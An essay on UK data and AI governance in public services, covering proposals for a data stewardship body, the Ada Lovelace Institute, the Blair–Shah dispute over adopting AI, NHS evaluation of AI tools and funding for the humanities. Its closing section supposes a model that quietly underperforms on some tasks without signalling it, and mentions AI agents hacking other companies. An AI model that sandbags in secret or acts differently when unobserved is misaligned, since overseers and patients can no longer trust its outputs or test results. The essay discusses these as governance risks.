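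The British Academy and the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, had proposed a body that could look across sectors. The Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017) announced their joint report that June. Its overarching principle was that systems for governing data should promote human flourishing, by making sure that data serves individuals and communities. Four supporting principles asked those systems to:

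- protect individual and collective rights and interests;
- make trade-offs transparently, accountably and inclusively;
- seek out good practice and learn from success and failure;
- enhance existing democratic governance.

Hardly anybody would object to these principles, which limits their usefulness for making decisions. The principle about trade-offs is the most demanding, and Ofqual would have failed it. Even "flourishing" was criticised by Irene Ng of the HAT Foundation Group, which promotes accounts that let individuals control their own data. She thought each person should decide whether to flourish.

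The report also recommended an independent stewardship body to oversee data governance as a whole. The body might anticipate and evaluate trends, build good practice and set standards, and enforce norms and remedy harm. It would work alongside the ICO and other regulators without replacing them. Genevra Richardson, who co-chaired the project, explained in *Data management and use* (Richardson, 2017) that the academies wanted the body because each sector had developed its own rules, with too little thought for what happens when somebody connects data across sectors.

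Shah was not yet at the British Academy, and his documented part in the report is small. The British Academy and Royal Society's *Submissions to our Call for Evidence* lists the Royal Statistical Society among 18 organisations and individuals that sent in views. Shah then wrote a short paper for a seminar on the proposed body in October 2017, arguing against creating an entirely new one.

The seminar papers appear in the British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use*. Shah wanted the ICO to take on the regulatory work, including face and voice recognition, gaps in data protection law, and how much explanation a regulator can expect from an algorithm's users. He also wanted the ICO to help other regulators understand the technology. He thought this would save time and money, and strengthen the ICO when it needed strengthening. The following month, he told MPs that the government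 should sort out the ICO's funding and set up an advisory committee on algorithms.

Shah would give the more reflective work to a Convention on Data Ethics, which the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds research, was planning. He thought the Convention should take a few questions at a time, settle them as far as it could and move on. It could clarify terms, develop a code of conduct for data scientists, hold public dialogue about linking datasets, and give companies a safe place to discuss the ethics of a project. His model was the regulation of fertility treatment, where the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority regulates and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which has no legal powers, thinks about what comes next. The government could put any remaining work out to tender.

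Shah had a stake in this, since the Royal Statistical Society was one of the organisations working with Nuffield on the Convention. But the society had recommended the same division of labour in April, before the academies reported. It had asked for an ethics council independent of government and with no regulatory function, so that the council could advise freely.

The ICO was a sensible choice for speed, but its remit is personal data, and many of the problems with algorithms fall outside it. Amoore's researchers had watched it inspect a border-targeting centre, where it could ask how officials used travellers' data but not how they analysed it. According to the seminar summary, data protection rules no longer apply once data has been anonymised. Shah listed some of these gaps as work for the regulator, but closing them would need new powers as well as more money.

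A different weakness of tendering is that someone must notice that a job needs doing, write the tender and check what happens after the contractor has finished. These tasks are much of what the academies wanted a steward to do.

The Open Data Institute, which Shah named as a possible contractor, argued that the people closest to a decision about data should often make it, and that the academies had reviewed the regulators but not the many other organisations already doing this work. It wanted the new body to build peer networks in which councils, companies or sports bodies share what they have learned, as the institute's local branches already did. Networks would probably spread good practice faster than a regulator could, but they offer much less to someone harmed by a member, because members have little reason to discipline each other.

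Ng warned the seminar that if rules are expensive to follow, internet companies can move to another country and serve the same customers from there, leaving the firms that comply to bear the cost and the state with less tax. This is a serious problem for rules on advertising or social media. It matters less for algorithms in public services, because a supplier that wants to sell to British hospitals has to accept their terms wherever its head office is.

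### The bodies that followed

The government announced its own Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2017, five weeks after the seminar. The British Academy's *The importance of governance in today’s data driven world* describes the Centre as partly a direct response to the academies' recommendation. Shah said in 2018 that the Centre looked likely to have "its work cut out". It advised ministers but never became the independent steward the academies had described. In 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which sat within the science and technology department.

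The Nuffield Foundation's Convention became the Ada Lovelace Institute. *Data ownership, rights and controls*, by the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade body techUK, records that the foundation established the institute in 2018 to ensure that data and AI work for people and society. The foundation committed £5 million over five years. The organisations that had helped it plan the Convention included those three, the Royal Statistical Society, the Alan Turing Institute, the medical research charity Wellcome and the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network. The institute's first chair was Alan Wilson, a mathematician who was then running the Turing Institute. The computer scientist Wendy Hall succeeded him. Shah served as vice chair.

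The reflective half of Shah's plan came about largely as he had described. Because a charitable foundation funds the institute, ministers who dislike its findings cannot simply rename it or absorb it into a department. But it depends on the foundation's continued funding, and it cannot compel companies or public bodies to hand over information.

The Ada Lovelace Institute can study how accountability works in practice and tell officials what it finds. *Algorithmic accountability in the public sector* (2023), written with the AI Now Institute, an American research group, examines the limits of legal and policy mechanisms for keeping public algorithms safe and accountable, and gives practical guidance to the officials who run them. An exams regulator could learn a good deal from such guidance before grading anyone, but it could also ignore the advice, and a pupil with the wrong grade would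 still need a regulator or a court.

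## Introducing AI into public services with the humanities and social sciences

Shah's September 2026 essay for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes much of the country's public research money, is mostly about the choices made while a council or hospital is still working out what it wants an algorithm to do. Many of the important choices come at this stage, but regulators usually examine an algorithm after somebody has decided to use it.

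### What to do before buying anything

Shah wrote the essay with research funders in mind, but it also works as advice to officials introducing AI. They should involve the public early, settle governance and liability, fit the tool to the organisation's workflow, skills and older computer systems, and ask who will benefit. Shah opposes an "ethics bolt on" added after the engineers have finished.

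Suppose a council wants an AI system to take calls about housing repairs. If it asks tenants first, it may learn that they mind plumbers not turning up much more than waiting on the phone, and that it should spend the money on plumbers. If it goes ahead, it and the supplier have to agree on who is liable when the system tells someone with a gas leak to call back on Monday. Staff will have to retype every job if the system cannot write to the database the plumbers use. And the council might save money while tenants who struggle to describe a fault to a machine wait longer than before.

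The advice about workflow and older systems draws on the historian David Edgerton, who argues that people overestimate invention and underestimate adoption. In *The Shock of the Old*, he points out that the German army of the Second World War, famous for its tanks and rockets, relied heavily on horses. Shah concludes that AI's hardest problems are "no longer about capability but about deployment, institutions and legitimacy".

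This is a useful reminder that introducing AI takes much more work than buying a clever system. It is a less reliable guide to timing, because AI models improve several times a year. A council that spends two years preparing for one model will find it obsolete, so it should invest its effort in things that outlast the model, such as clean records and staff who can judge its output.

Shah cites Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, for the point that technology does not automatically have progressive effects. Around six in ten people in the King's College London survey expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. In a public service, the more immediate question is whether the savings return to the people who use it. Shah wants officials to ask this, but does not say what they should do if the answer is no.

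### The argument with Tony Blair

The former prime minister Tony Blair wants the state to adopt AI much faster. His institute made the case in *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024), a joint report with Faculty, a British company that sells applied AI. The report estimated that AI could raise public-sector productivity by £40 billion a year after costs, or £200 billion over five years.

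They think public services are in a "doom loop". The same service costs more every year, so governments delay investment and hold down pay. Good staff then leave, backlogs grow and quality falls. They think AI could end this, while spending more on the current model or cutting services would not, because so much government work is one process repeated on a huge scale. They say existing tools could cut the cost of public consultations by 80%, saving £65 million a year. Better triage could also clear the backlog of new claims for Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with long-term illness or disability, within ten months and for less than £100,000 in extra processing costs.

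In *Tony Blair is wrong*, an October reply in the New Statesman, Shah (2024) said that rushing to add unproved technology to complex services was unlikely to work. He recalled that thousands of NHS computers had been running Windows XP, which the service was supposed to phase out in 2014. He would accept AI hype if ministers needed it as political cover for investing in basic IT.

Shah and Macon-Cooney and colleagues all want departments to link their data, and Macon-Cooney and colleagues ask for upfront funding to do it. They disagree most about risk. Macon-Cooney and colleagues ask the National Audit Office to change how it judges value for money, so that departments will tolerate more risk of failure. Shah, who joined the audit office's board that year, wants much better evidence of costs and benefits.

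How much failure a department should tolerate surely depends on who suffers from it. When a tool for drafting job adverts fails, someone has to rewrite the advert, but a failure in sorting disability claims may leave someone without money. Shah would therefore start with dull back-office work and leave high-stakes decisions until later. *Ensnared by Enchantment* (Rumens, 2024), a blog post by a technology worker who admired Shah's article, suggests that at least one council has done well with modest tools, including a translation service that saves tens of thousands of pounds a year. But the dull work may not be worth anything like £40 billion.

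Shah also worries about people whom digital services leave out. He writes that one in five people with household incomes under £25,000 never use the internet. He puts the share at almost a third among disabled people and close to half among people of 65 and older. This is a strong argument against moving a service to an app, but a weaker one against software that helps officials sort paper claims faster, since claimants need not go online.

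His other evidence is an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to flag high-risk benefit claims. Two-thirds of the claims it flagged turned out to be legitimate. How bad that is depends on how common incorrect claims are. If one claim in 30 is incorrect, checking the flagged claims finds incorrect ones at ten times the rate of random checks. The main concern is then how the department treats the people whose flagged claims are legitimate, because a quick check does them little harm but a suspended payment could make them lose their home.

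Trials of AI in government give some support to each side. In late 2024 the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. It announced in June 2025 that they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated 1,000 licences over the same months. Its staff also saved time on some written work. The department found no robust evidence that this made them more productive, but it had collected little data on the question.

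Blair can fairly say that these were early tools and that today's are far better. But the time staff say they saved does not automatically save money. A department gains only if it does more work or employs fewer people, and somebody has to manage that change, which is Shah's point about institutions. Neither trial covered the decisions about benefits or treatment where the two sides disagree most.

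The DeepMind case exposed the problem of individual NHS trusts negotiating alone. Shah suggests that schools, councils and trusts band together when they buy. He also warns them against becoming locked in to a provider that runs the platform for their services. These aims can conflict, because a very large joint contract suits the largest suppliers, which are the hardest to leave.

### Testing AI in the health service

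Shah applied the same thinking to health in a February 2025 lecture for the Health Foundation, a charity. Digital Health's *‘AI can’t just be overlaid on a failing health service’* (2025) reported that he asked why AI should fare better than the NHS's earlier failed digital projects.

Hospitals cannot easily find out which AI products work. Shah said that some sellers had relabelled simple algorithms as AI, and that buyers had to choose between companies' hyped press releases and newspaper stories about failures. Each trust also evaluates every product for itself. Healthcare Management's *Missing parts* quotes Shah's alternative, a central "one and done" evaluation that would clear a tool for all trusts. Trusts could then stop over-evaluating useful, low-risk tools, and experts could concentrate on the difficult ones.

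This would save much duplicated work, but it fits awkwardly with what Shah takes from Edgerton. If success depends on workflow and older systems, a tool that works in one hospital may fail in the next. A national test can show that software reads X-rays accurately, but each hospital still has to find out whether a doctor sees the result in time to act on it. Suppliers also update their products, so the model a hospital uses in December may not be the one the evaluators tested in January. Because the central body would have to test again after each major update, "one and done" is probably the wrong name for its evaluations.

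The NHS also needs people who can do the testing. Shah wanted more statisticians, as well as staff who understand the technology well enough to tell a hospital if it is "being massively fleeced". Such people can earn much more elsewhere, and he admitted he had no easy answer.

Shah called data "the unsexy cousin of AI" and said that GP records were a particular problem because they do not link well to the rest of the system. Each practice is the data controller for its patients' records, and Digital Health quotes him as saying "you need to solve" this. He pointed out that the political will to link data existed during the pandemic. He is right that having thousands of separate controllers slows research. But GPs who can refuse to share data are also a check on bad schemes such as care.data. If GPs lost that power, patients would need another protection, such as an opt-out that is easy to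 find and use.

Shah's last worry was that AI optimises whatever is easy to measure, though he said he did not want to overstate this. A booking system could cut waiting times by sending each patient to the first free doctor, and nobody would record what patients lost by seeing a different doctor each time. In his summary of the lecture, he asked the NHS to use its buying power to signal what it wants from technology in prevention, social care and mental health. That seems sensible, since companies will otherwise build what is easiest to sell.

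### What SHAPE would contribute

These disciplines are collectively called SHAPE (Social Sciences, Humanities and the Arts for People and the Economy). Shah argues that many of the big questions about AI are old ones, such as how labour markets absorb new technology and how to govern institutions that make decisions about people. Lawyers, economists and historians have long worked on these questions. In the repairs example, a lawyer could draft the liability terms, and a linguist could test whether the system understands the tenants.

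England's 2020 exam grades probably show the need for the humanities and social sciences better than anything in the essay. Before the grades came out that August, a philosopher or a sociologist of education could have asked whether a pupil should lose a grade because of other people's results.

Shah gives three current examples of this kind of work. The British Academy runs a programme on what makes a good digital society, which Shah linked in 2024 to public services that give more weight to relationships and to what users say. The Arts and Humanities Research Council funds the research programme Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID). The two organisations have also jointly placed humanities and social science researchers, called Innovation Fellows, in government, including at the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models.

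The placements look the most promising, because a researcher inside the institute can influence a test while colleagues are still designing it. But Shah does not name a decision that any of the three changed, an omission he would not accept from a company selling software to the NHS. The British Academy's *Autumn budget 2026* (2026), a submission to the Treasury, goes a little further and credits philosophical research at Oxford with helping to shape international approaches to AI governance and safety. That is still a claim about influence on policy, and it does not show whether any service improved.

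### Courses, academics and jobs

Public bodies can only hire these people if universities keep training them. In *We need humanities more than ever in the age of AI*, a Financial Times article published by July 2026, Shah argued that universities were cutting humanities courses just as demand for them might be about to rise. He thinks it plausible that employers will pay more for critical and creative thinking as AI gets better at well-defined problems with plenty of data.

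He wrote that the number of early-career humanities academics had fallen by 20% over the past decade. The Academy's own research paper, *Pathways for early career SHAPE academics are in decline* (Thornborough, Roblero and Cullen, 2026), found the same 20% fall over a slightly shorter period, between 2016/17 and 2024/25. In history, over the longer period from 2012/13, the number of early-career academics fell by 32% while the number of professors rose by 23%. Universities have kept their senior staff and hired fewer early-career academics to succeed them.

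The fall in early-career staff is much less general than talk of SHAPE might suggest. Their numbers in the social sciences grew by 22% between 2016/17 and 2023/24, then dropped 8% in a year, and the arts still had 30% more than in 2012/13. The worst losses were in languages, with French down 57%. This is a serious problem for diplomacy and trade, but less obviously for a hospital introducing AI, which probably needs lawyers, economists and sociologists more than scholars of French.

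There are also regional gaps. The British Academy's *Cold spots* defines a cold spot as an area where a subject is not offered within commuting distance. Cullen reports in *Subject cold spots are growing. We need to address the root causes* that Cumbria's last degree in English literature and language has closed to new students. In 2024–25 history enrolments rose by 6% in the Russell Group of research universities and fell by 5% elsewhere. Regional gaps matter most to students who cannot afford to move, and 56% of UK undergraduates studied close to home in 2023/24, according to the British Academy's *University course closures leave students unable to study many SHAPE subjects* (2025).

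There is less evidence for the claim about jobs. In the 2025/26 edition of *What do graduates do?*, a survey of people 15 months after they finished their degrees, 58% of humanities graduates with jobs were in professional-level roles, compared with 71.9% across all subjects. Nearly 17% were in clerical, secretarial and administrative work, about twice the average. Language models are already good at much of that work and at writing marketing copy, another common job for these graduates.

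Shah was making a forecast, so figures about people who graduated a few years ago cannot refute it. Later data do not show AI destroying graduate jobs either. Ball's *A cooling not a collapse* attributes a small rise in unemployment among 2023/24 graduates, from 6% to 7%, mainly to a weak economy. Computing graduates had the highest unemployment rate, at nearly 10%, but this gives Shah's forecast limited support. Wonkhe's *Graduate Outcomes 2023-24* notes that the pattern is older than ChatGPT, and that only 32% of graduates completed the survey.

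Shah also quotes Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who expects the humanities to matter more than ever. She may be right, but AI now does creative and critical work in addition to calculations, and Shah does not explain why employers would keep paying people to do that work. The need for good judgement in public services is a stronger reason to keep humanities courses open than a prediction about graduate salaries.

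### Reserving money for the human questions

Shah ends the UKRI essay by asking other funders of AI to reserve a proportion of their money for "the human questions". He has an obvious interest in this, since some of that money would presumably go to people the British Academy exists to support. The Academy funds research in the humanities and social sciences, distributing over £37 million for discovery research in 2025/26, and its budget submission asks the government to invest more in such research.

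That is a reason to check the argument, just as there is reason to check a Blair report whose co-author sells AI to governments. Shah does not say what proportion he wants or how a funder would know whether it had spent the money well. One precedent is the Human Genome Project, which set aside 3% to 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. The money paid for much scholarship, but critics complained that it had little effect on policy.

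A separate fund could easily produce the bolt-on that Shah warns against, with engineers building the system and ethicists writing about it separately. A funder could instead require any project that puts AI into a public service to pay for a study of how staff and users fare with it, and to change the system in response. Social scientists would still get much of the work, but they would have to show that it was useful.

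### When the technology is the problem

If Shah is wrong about where AI's hardest problems lie, funders should be more careful about moving money away from technical research. Shah himself mentions recent cases of AI agents hacking into other companies or otherwise behaving harmfully. He treats them as a cause of public concern, but they are also an unsolved engineering problem.

A less visible failure could be harder to deal with. Suppose a model worked carefully on most tasks but did worse work on others, depending on how someone described the task, and gave no sign of the difference. The model would not lack capability, so Shah's sentence would still be true in a narrow sense. But this would not be a problem of deployment, institutions or legitimacy either, because better staff training or a clearer contract would not make the model do its best.

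Such a model would make Shah's remedies harder to carry out. Central evaluation relies on a tool behaving on the ward as it did in the test, and this model might not. Liability rules can make a supplier pay for harm, but only after somebody notices it.

The humanities can still help decide when a model should refuse a task, which is a question for philosophers and lawyers as much as for engineers. If the imagined model held back because a task conflicted with the moral values its makers had taught it, an open refusal might be better than quietly doing the work badly, though getting it to refuse openly is a technical problem.

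How far an official can rely on Shah's ordering of the problems therefore depends on what the system is allowed to do. For a council buying a translation tool, budgets, staff and older software are probably the hard part. A hospital that lets an AI agent act on patients' records also needs evidence that the agent will follow instructions when nobody is checking, and consulting the public cannot provide that evidence.
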